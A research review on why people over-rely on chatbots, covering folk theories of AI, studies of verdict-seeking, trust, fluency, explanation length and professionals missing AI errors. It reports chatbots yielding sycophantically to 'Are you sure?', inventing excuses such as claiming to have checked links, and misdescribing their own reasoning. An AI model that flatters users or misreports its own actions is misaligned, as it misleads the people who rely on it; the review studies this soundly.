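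Research led by Aalto University in Finland bears more directly on over-reliance. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues gave people logic problems from the American law-school admission test, with or without ChatGPT, and promised extra pay for accurately judging their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports two experiments, with 246 and 452 participants. In the first, people using the chatbot scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, and many just pasted in the question and accepted the solution.

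People who considered themselves more AI-literate judged their performance less accurately and were more overconfident. Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with a chatbot. That may be right, but overestimating a total score doesn't show which answers people wrongly trusted. Someone who expects 16 right answers and gets 12 might still have a good idea of which ones were doubtful.

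The link may also arise because some people rate themselves highly on most things. They will report both more knowledge of AI and a better score, even if their knowledge has no effect on their judgement. In another study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-reports about generative AI did not predict how they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task or how well they did. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues is a partial exception, since people who claimed more technical knowledge coped better with wrong answers.

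Tully and colleagues avoided the problem of self-rating by testing knowledge, but they too compared people who already differed. Those who knew more about AI also tended to know more history, biology, geography and literature (r = 0.51). The link with AI use remained after they controlled for this general knowledge and several other traits, though people may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Neither they nor Fernandes and colleagues taught anyone about AI, so their results don't show whether explaining next-word prediction would make students use chatbots less, judge themselves less accurately or catch more errors.

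## When users treat the chatbot as an oracle or a person

In the study by Tully and colleagues, people who knew less about AI tended to see chatbots as magical. Someone who sees a chatbot this way may accept its answers without any idea of how it produces them. This is close to the oracle theory, the belief that a chatbot is an authority whose verdict can settle a question. The person theory is the belief that a chatbot has human-like knowledge, intentions or insight into itself. The two are easy to confuse because either can lead a user to trust a chatbot, but a user can hold one without the other. For example, someone may think of a chatbot as an infallible machine with no inner life, or as a friendly companion that often gets things wrong.

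### What each theory predicts

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong closing date for a grant application. A user with the oracle theory has little reason to check the date, and if a colleague remembers a different one, the user will probably think the colleague is mistaken. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 ChatGPT users. One imagined that people without a technical background would think "the computer must know; it knows all this other stuff".

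A user who treats the chatbot as a person has more reason to doubt the date, because people make mistakes. But they are likely to test it as they would a colleague's memory, by asking "Are you sure?" or "Where did you see that?" A colleague may remember reading the date on the funder's website, and will often hesitate if they are guessing, but a chatbot can reply confidently in either case.

The theories also predict different reactions when the user discovers the right date. A user with the oracle theory should lose a lot of trust, because the error undermines the chatbot's authority, unless they can blame something else, such as their own question. Another of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees, who felt she was not getting the most out of ChatGPT, said, "Nothing wrong with the machine. It's my lack of knowledge". A user with the person theory should be more forgiving and expect the chatbot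 to learn from the mistake.

Older experiments fit both predictions. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them err. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites a 2016 study by de Visser and colleagues in which people's trust in human-like agents held up better after errors. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither shows how chatbot users treat the next answer after an error.

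### Asking for verdicts

The best evidence on how people consult chatbots as oracles comes from *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Cheng also led the earlier study of metaphors for AI. The researchers examined what people type when they have a personal question, and distinguished requests for a verdict from requests for help reaching one.

| What the user wants | Request for a verdict | Request for help |
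|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Asking for several ways to read the text |
| A moral judgement | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Asking what could make the criticism fair or unfair |
| A decision | "What should my fitness goals be?" | Asking how people choose fitness goals |
| A personal message | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Asking for changes to the user's own draft |

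They applied this scheme to about 68,000 prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, and to 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the prompts and messages into nine categories. Its labels matched those of each of two human experts on just under three-quarters of a test sample, which is good for that many categories but still leaves many errors.

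In both public collections, people asked for a verdict more than 90% of the time when they wanted to understand someone or judge right and wrong, and about 45% of the time when they had a decision to make. People also ask friends questions like "Was my manager unfair?", and few would ask a friend to list the relevant considerations, so the 90% figure is less alarming than it looks.

Whether people are asking for more verdicts depends on the measure. Among the 52 donors' personal questions, the odds that a given person's question asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. Requests for verdicts did not clearly rise as a share of all the donors' messages, partly because the donors asked chatbots to write fewer personal messages for them. The larger public collection, which ends in May 2024, also showed no overall change. But the donors' total number of messages roughly doubled each year,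 so the number of verdicts they asked for more than doubled.

Before seeing the analysis, only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent kind of request, and they tended to overestimate how often they asked for help in thinking something through. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Self-report surveys will therefore probably underestimate how often people treat chatbots as oracles. After seeing their results, 19 donors said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts, but nobody checked whether they did.

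Asking for a verdict also doesn't mean accepting it. Cheng and colleagues point out that people have long used oracles, tarot cards and coin flips to discover what they already wanted. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, and feels disappointed when it recommends staying, has learned that they wanted to leave without deferring to the chatbot. The researchers recorded what people asked but not what they did next, so their figures measure behaviour that fits the oracle theory, not how many people believe it.

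They also ran an experiment that helps to separate the oracle theory from the person theory. 520 Americans who were facing a decision discussed it with an AI model, which the researchers introduced either as an AI or as another participant. Requests for verdicts made up 20.0% of messages to partners introduced as AIs and 11.1% of messages to partners introduced as people. If people asked chatbots for verdicts only because chatbots seem human, the partners introduced as people should have received at least as large a share of these requests. However, the models introduced as people had different instructions and gave different replies, which may account for some of the gap.

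Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, those who had described AI with warmer metaphors were more likely to ask for a verdict. Each standard deviation increase in warmth multiplied the odds by 1.55. So the oracle and person theories can also reinforce each other, as when someone thinks of a chatbot as a friend who knows everything.

### When there is no outside answer

Nobody can measure over-reliance for a question like "Should I quit my job?", because nobody can mark the replies right or wrong. The answer depends on what the person values and on circumstances that keep changing. Even the outcome doesn't show which choice was better, because someone who stays never finds out how leaving would have gone. A user who has caught a chatbot inventing references knows that it makes mistakes, but no similar discovery is likely to correct their trust in its advice about a marriage.

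Other people can answer some personal questions. The user can ask the woman who sent the text message whether she is upset. The manager can explain the criticism, and a colleague who was in the room can say whether it seemed fair. The chatbot has only the user's account, and chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a one-sided account makes a one-sided verdict more likely. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which discussing a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

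Even advice about what to do usually rests on facts that the user can check. Advice to quit a job, for example, may depend on the notice period, the number of vacancies in the field and how long the user's savings would last. The user can look these up in a contract, on job sites and in a bank statement. An error in any of them may make the advice wrong, but the user still has to decide how much security matters to them even when the facts are correct.

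Cheng and colleagues tried to make chatbots less directive. Telling a model that the user wanted to work the matter out for themselves reduced the share of replies that supplied an interpretation, a decision or a script. Further training on pairs of replies, with the less directive one marked as better, had a similar effect on four smaller models. But when 198 people compared replies, they preferred the less directive one only 46% of the time. When asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose it 53% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. The researchers did not test whether such replies change what users go on to ask or decide.

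### Which mental capacities go with taking advice

Many users credit chatbots with intelligence without believing they are human. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports an Elon University survey of 500 American users of language models from January 2025, with a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points. About half (49%) thought the models they used were smarter than themselves, including 26% who thought them a lot smarter. Fewer (39%) said the model they used most could think and reason at least some of the time, and 25% said it acted as if it made moral judgements.

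Not everyone in the 49% holds the oracle theory. A patient may think their doctor is smarter than they are and still get a second opinion. In the same survey, 23% of users said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on information from a model. This figure excludes mistakes that users never noticed.

Colombatto and colleagues tested which beliefs about a chatbot's mind are associated with taking its advice. In summer 2024, 410 Americans answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what was presented as ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings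 fell into two groups: intelligence (such as memory, knowing and deciding), which averaged 59, and experience (such as happiness, hope and passion), which averaged 12.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who attributed more capacity for experience to it took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest this is because an AI with emotions may seem volatile or biased. People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT was conscious reported more general trust in it (r = 0.25) but did not take more of its advice (r = −0.10). A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have given the wrong impression of their behavior.

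The participants' accuracy hardly changed, rising from 62.7% to 63.1%. The published averages imply that when participants disagreed with the advice, they switched to it about 60% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. That gives a d′ of less than 0.1, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. Crediting ChatGPT with intelligence probably made people readier to accept both. This was reasonable, since the real ChatGPT might well have known the populations better than they did, and nothing in the task showed them which advice had been wrong.

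These results suggest that, for factual questions, the part of the person theory that matters most is one it shares with the oracle theory, the belief that a chatbot knows and reasons. Believing that a chatbot has feelings may matter more for advice about relationships, as Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge. Designers can affect such beliefs, since *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that description alone affected them. A warm tone may work differently, since few of Yazan and colleagues' participants mentioned it as a reason for trusting an answer.

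### Lies, lapses and signs of will

A person who says something false may be lying, mistaken or acting on a hidden motive, and users who see a chatbot as a person can interpret its errors in any of these ways. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced nonsense, which novices took as the model acting on its own. Some participants came to see the chatbot, which had seemed soothing and polite, as an "alien", while others saw it as a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind.

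One possible explanation, from *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025), is that humans evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking a rustle in the leaves for a lion is safer than failing to notice a real one. Someone who sees hostile intent behind nonsense is more likely to stop using the chatbot than to check its next answer. Nonsense is also easy to notice, so we can learn little from these reactions about how people respond to plausible fabrications.

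Zhan and colleagues studied more ordinary errors by surveying 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had received replies they considered deceptive. Of these respondents, 54% had received oversimplified answers, 47% outdated information and 16% fabricated stories. Nine of the 12 people the researchers then interviewed said that ChatGPT could not deceive anyone on purpose, because it had no consciousness. One interviewee, an engineer at a robotics company, said, "I take it as incompetence." *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on AI and misinformation, also treats fabrications as the errors of a system with no intent to deceive.

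After encountering errors, 54% of those surveyed carried on using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% decided to stop. The survey included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, so it missed anyone who had given up on it earlier. Half of the respondents blamed ChatGPT's designers for misleading answers, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. Blaming ChatGPT is weak evidence that people think of it as a person, because they also blame objects such as faulty brakes.

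Most interviewees said they decided whether to check an answer based on how much it mattered, regardless of what they thought had caused earlier errors. This works only if they can check it. A solicitor who said he checked almost every reply admitted that, on unfamiliar subjects, "I would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth". He didn't think ChatGPT meant to deceive anyone, but he treated it as an oracle on those subjects.

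People can also treat a chatbot as if it had a mind while denying that it has one. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents that they acknowledged had none. The person theory is therefore easier to detect in how users respond to an error than in what they say they believe. The words commonly used for chatbot errors may encourage people to treat chatbots this way. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) argues that "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" all borrow from talk about human minds, and that none of them helps us understand the mistakes.

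### Asking a chatbot why it was wrong

One common reaction to an error is to ask the chatbot to explain it. In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examined 24 real conversations in which users noticed a chatbot's error and pursued it over several messages. One user pointed out that the asteroid Perdix is number 8758, not 11195 as ChatGPT had stated. ChatGPT agreed, and the user asked, "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" ChatGPT denied hallucinating and blamed "an error in the information provided". When the user asked where that information came from, ChatGPT said it had no specific external source.

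Erdal explains that such a reply depends on patterns in the training text, the behaviour that further training rewarded and the conversation so far. None of these records how the model arrived at 11195. The conversation does contain the wrong number, the correction and a request for a reason. People asked for a reason usually give one, so the model generates something that reads like a reason.

ChatGPT produces apologies in the same way. Another user asked for their laptop's software page and got a dead link. ChatGPT apologised and gave a second link, then a third, but both were also dead. When the user complained, it replied, "It seems like the link may have changed since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. A third user told ChatGPT that its account of a Canadian court case was wrong. It replied "You are correct" and produced a new account that was also wrong. The answers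 improved only after the user pasted in 175 words from a reliable source, and even then an old error reappeared in a later paragraph.

Erdal looked for conversations with repeated apologies, and these three date from the early years of ChatGPT, so they can't show how often an apology comes before another error. But they do show why an apology is poor evidence of a correction. The useful part of the third user's message was the pasted text, which gave the model something accurate to work from. Similarly, four of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees said that ChatGPT's answers improved after they objected, and all four had given explicit instructions. No interviewee reported an improvement after only telling it that it was wrong.

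Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" can make it abandon a right answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues challenged chatbots' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that when challenged it takes back all of those and 98% of the right ones. Then only 10.2% of the answers it takes back are wrong, so an apology is almost no evidence of an error. Newer models may keep their right answers more often, but a user can't tell from one apology whether the model had found an error or was just yielding to the challenge.

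Models can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Self-reports are not always wrong, though. In the later *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence that the model has some access to its own states, but that access is far too unreliable for a user who wants to know why a date was wrong.

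A chatbot can give a better account of what it did when the conversation contains a record of it. If it has searched the web, its queries and results may still be in the context window, and it can report them like any other text. Users should check that report against the search log or linked pages, where the product shows them, because models sometimes leave out problems they ran into.

Explanations also affect how much people rely on the answer. In-Mind's article describes an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024) in which participants estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one, but less when the explanation suggested the advice might be poor. So asking for reasons can help if the reply mentions something the user can judge, such as an assumption about a population or a date. Otherwise,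 a fluent explanation is likely only to reassure the user.

### What confidence and agreement can tell a user

A chatbot's stated confidence can give some indication of whether its answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had models estimate the probability that their own answers were true. In a suitable format, large models gave higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, although their estimates were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task. A confident tone in conversation is different, and may come more from training than from any such estimate. Users may also judge confidence by what they already believe. In the experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people judged how sure humans and AI systems were of their choices. Their expectations about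 accuracy affected these judgements even when the humans and AI systems had behaved identically.

Agreement between repeated answers is often more useful. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled several answers to the same question and grouped those with the same meaning. The entropy is the sum of −p log p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is zero when every answer means the same thing, and rises as their meanings diverge. High entropy was a good sign of fabrication. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would have had the highest entropy possible for three answers.

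The method can't catch an error that the model makes every time, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Each attempt also needs a new conversation, because in the same conversation the model generates its second answer from text that includes the first. If three new conversations give three different closing dates for the grant, at least two are wrong. If all three give the same date, the chatbot may have taken it from the same outdated page each time, so the applicant still has to check the funder's website.

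## Fluent answers and the errors users miss

When a chatbot gives the wrong closing date for a grant, the answer is as clear and well formatted as a correct one. Applicants can't spot the mistake unless they know the real date or look it up, and this is true whether they think of the chatbot as a database, a word predictor or a well-informed friend.

Clear writing may also make a chatbot's mistakes easier to accept. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true when it is easy to take in, and they call this ease processing fluency. Clear prose is much weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person. People usually explain a subject better when they understand it, but a chatbot usually writes clearly whether or not its answer is correct.

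Direct evidence about the effects of fluency in chatbots is limited. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots in three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so the denser tasks may not explain the shift. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes people readier to accept automated advice, but found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers in fluent and in clumsy prose.

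Readers do not seem to register errors unconsciously either. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers recorded people's brain activity as they read AI-generated text. Responses to false and accurate words differed only when the reader recognised the error. The paper suggests that fluent, plausible text weakens the brain's detection of conflict. But the result would be the same if readers didn't know the facts, and the paper acknowledges that recognising an error may depend on relevant knowledge.

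People also compare an answer with what they expected. When Shoufan and Esmaeil's students described spotting errors by impression, nearly half of their comments were about answers that seemed inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. One student looked for answers far from what they expected, even on problems they could not solve. This check can catch an absurd answer, but it will miss an error that matches the user's own guess.

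### Longer explanations and users' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its wording. They showed 301 Americans questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

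The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. They compared this confidence with people's estimates using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones gives 1.

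| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and just over 0.3 for people. The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to people.

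People also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions across a range of model confidence levels, so there were more hard questions than in a random sample, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants may have had a fair idea of how often chatbots are right on ordinary questions, but that would not explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

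In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still with long ones. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC, a measure of this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without one, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

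Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading superficially and using length as a cue. Length may have impressed them because it looks like a sign of effort, though participants weren't asked why. A person who writes a detailed explanation has usually spent time on the problem, whereas a model can generate another hundred words about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one. Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students, however, thought that over-explaining something simple was a warning sign.

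Many chatbots now display reasoning before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that an AI system that seems to have human capacities becomes a plausible candidate for taking over people's judgement. If so, displayed reasoning could increase over-reliance by encouraging the person theory. This argument is theoretical, and to test it, an experiment would need to show people the same wrong answer with and without the reasoning.

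The models' explanations may be persuasive because people tend to prefer detailed answers, and training on those preferences rewards detail. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that once a model has generated an answer, it generates further text that fits that answer. An explanation produced this way will support the answer whether it is right or wrong.

Most participants also lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Participants chose its answer to 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions, so overruling it slightly lowered their accuracy on average. People who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50% were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

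### Cognitive surrender

Knowledge matters less when people could work out the answer themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people attempted seven such puzzles. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0%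 of the puzzles it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% of those it was set to answer wrongly, including puzzles on which they did not consult it.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool but keep thinking for themselves. However, their figures measure what people answered, not how much they thought. Someone who worked through a puzzle, reached the obvious but wrong answer and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered.

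Suppose that people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. Out of 100 puzzles on which they saw a wrong answer, they would have got about 54 wrong anyway, but with the chatbot they got about 81 wrong. By this rough estimate, the chatbot turned about 27 right answers into wrong ones, a serious effect but much smaller than the 80% over-reliance rate suggests. Because every planted error was the obvious answer, the experiment can't show how many people would have followed an error that went against their intuition.

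Another experiment had 450 online participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right.

| When people consulted the chatbot | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed (over-reliance) | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |

Payment and feedback reduced over-reliance, and people also followed more of the chatbot's right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of it. They seem to have worked harder on the puzzles. On one puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, 64.2% of people with payment and feedback were right, compared with 42.4% of the others. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so we don't know which mattered more. In ordinary use, people seldom find out straight away whether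 an answer was right.

Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, reports their view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. A test of seven puzzles is too narrow to establish that.

### A model that was nearly always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro used a model that got almost every test question wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few web pages mention such details, so a model trained on text was likely to make them up. Participants could always decline to answer.

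In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. In a repeat where all the advice was wrong, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when accuracy earned no money, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. The model therefore led people to answer when they had no idea, and also to miss questions they would have got right by themselves. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it.

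Three of the experiments also tested payment. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. Payment raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. It also led people to consult the model less often when they had the choice. But they still declined no more than 8% of the time. In the first of these experiments, people with AI and payment gave right answers 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, so they lost an average of about 6 cents per question, whereas they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

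Payment helped less here than in Shaw and Nave's experiment, perhaps because the participants had no feedback and couldn't work out the colour of a uniform by thinking harder. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and people declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

### What a deliberately poor model can tell us

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know the model's name or how badly it did on these questions. If their own chatbots were usually right, they could reasonably expect the same of this one. The experiments show that the advice did damage, but not that people were careless in following it.

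Testing people with a weak model can show what they do when an answer is wrong, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a chatbot does overall. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered the film questions correctly, although every one tested failed on the hardest question. People would probably have scored higher with access to these models.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people solved 45.8% of the puzzles without a chatbot, 71.0% when they had access to one that answered correctly, and 31.5% when it answered wrongly. As a rough estimate, people with access to a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time would solve about 67% (0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5), and they would do worse than people without one only if it was wrong more than about 64% of the time. This assumes that people treat each answer the same way however often the chatbot errs. They may well accept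 a larger share of its errors when errors are rare, so an experiment with many errors can overstate the total harm while understating the chance that a given error is accepted.

### Which fabrications people notice

People catch an error most easily when something outside the answer exposes it. A library catalogue can show that a cited work doesn't exist, and running faulty code can produce an error message. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students received code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but didn't work when tested. An argument with a flawed step has no such test, so the reader has to understand the argument well enough to find the flaw.

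But running the code or looking up the reference catches only some errors, and an omission leaves nothing to test. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. The auditors found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians who used that draft removed it. Six drafts left something out. When the physicians wrote notes on those six cases by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time, so many would probably not have noticed it was missing from a draft.

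Such differences can distort people's reports of which errors are common. Suppose a chatbot gives a student 10 invented references and 40 faulty arguments, and the student notices 8 of the references and 4 of the arguments. Two-thirds of the errors the student reports will be invented references, although these make up only a fifth of the total.

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, about 68% of participants said they had encountered fabrications, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Of those who had, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a method that would miss a well-written fabrication. People who said they had never encountered a fabrication may have seen none, or may have believed the ones they saw. One unsure participant acknowledged this possibility: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

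### How well trained professionals detect errors

Expertise should help most with errors that have no simple test. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches medical literature and cites its sources. After judging whether each source supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

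The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. Treating both figures as rates of switching gives a d′ of about 0.7, well above the score of the people who took ChatGPT's supposed advice about country populations, although the tasks were very different.

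In those 17 cases, the physicians had just given the right answer, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain why they abandoned it, though some may have been guessing. Physicians abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, and only two of 25 when they did not. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves. Despite instructions to keep the two judgements separate, a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously.

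Physicians also missed errors in a task closer to everyday work. In a study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained errors or potentially harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to correct each error adequately. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. They sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so some of them must have changed the wording and left the error in, which makes editing weak evidence that someone has checked the content.

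Experience reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists went from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest.

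Other estimates are much lower. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists made errors because of AI suggestions about 7% of the time. Such figures depend heavily on which decisions researchers include in the total. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the 17 abandoned answers were 35% of the cases in which this could happen but only 2% of all the physicians' decisions.

### How much is left for folk theories to explain

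The radiologists in the mammogram experiment often followed wrong suggestions, even though these were categories on a standard scale, with no fluent prose or long explanation. Fluency therefore can't be the whole cause of over-reliance. None of these experiments measured participants' theories of why AI systems err, so the share of over-reliance due to those theories is unknown.

Studies of AI literacy, a rough substitute for such measurements, suggest that the share may be modest once someone is reading an answer. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), participants relied on a model's analysis whatever their knowledge of the subject, and their interaction measures did not differ significantly by AI literacy. *The Siren Song of LLMs* also found no clear relationship between self-rated AI literacy and recognising manipulative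 replies. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, however, a one-standard-deviation rise in trust in AI went with odds of following a wrong answer that were about 3.5 times as high. An oracle theory could well produce such trust, but people rated their trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected their ratings.

These experiments also gave folk theories little chance to affect reliance. Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the trivia answers, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. A folk theory probably matters most when people decide whether to check an answer and what to check it against, and these instructions largely removed that decision.

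Over-reliance in ordinary use depends on both reading and checking:

over-reliance = (1 − c) × (1 − r) + c × (1 − k)

where c is the share of wrong answers that the user checks, r is the chance of spotting an error just by reading and k is the chance of finding it by checking. Suppose that a user checks 40% of wrong answers, spots 20% of errors by reading and finds 80% by checking. Over-reliance is then 56%. A better folk theory that led the user to check 60% would reduce it to 44%. Enough knowledge of the subject to spot 40% of errors by reading would have the same effect, but it could take years of study, and the user would need it for every subject they ask about.

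## Explaining to users how the chatbot works

Explaining how a chatbot works is the obvious way to give users a better folk theory, which would reduce over-reliance if it led them to check more of the chatbot's wrong answers. To test this, researchers have to randomly assign people different explanations and compare which answers they accept. Simply comparing people who already understand AI with people who don't would be misleading, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

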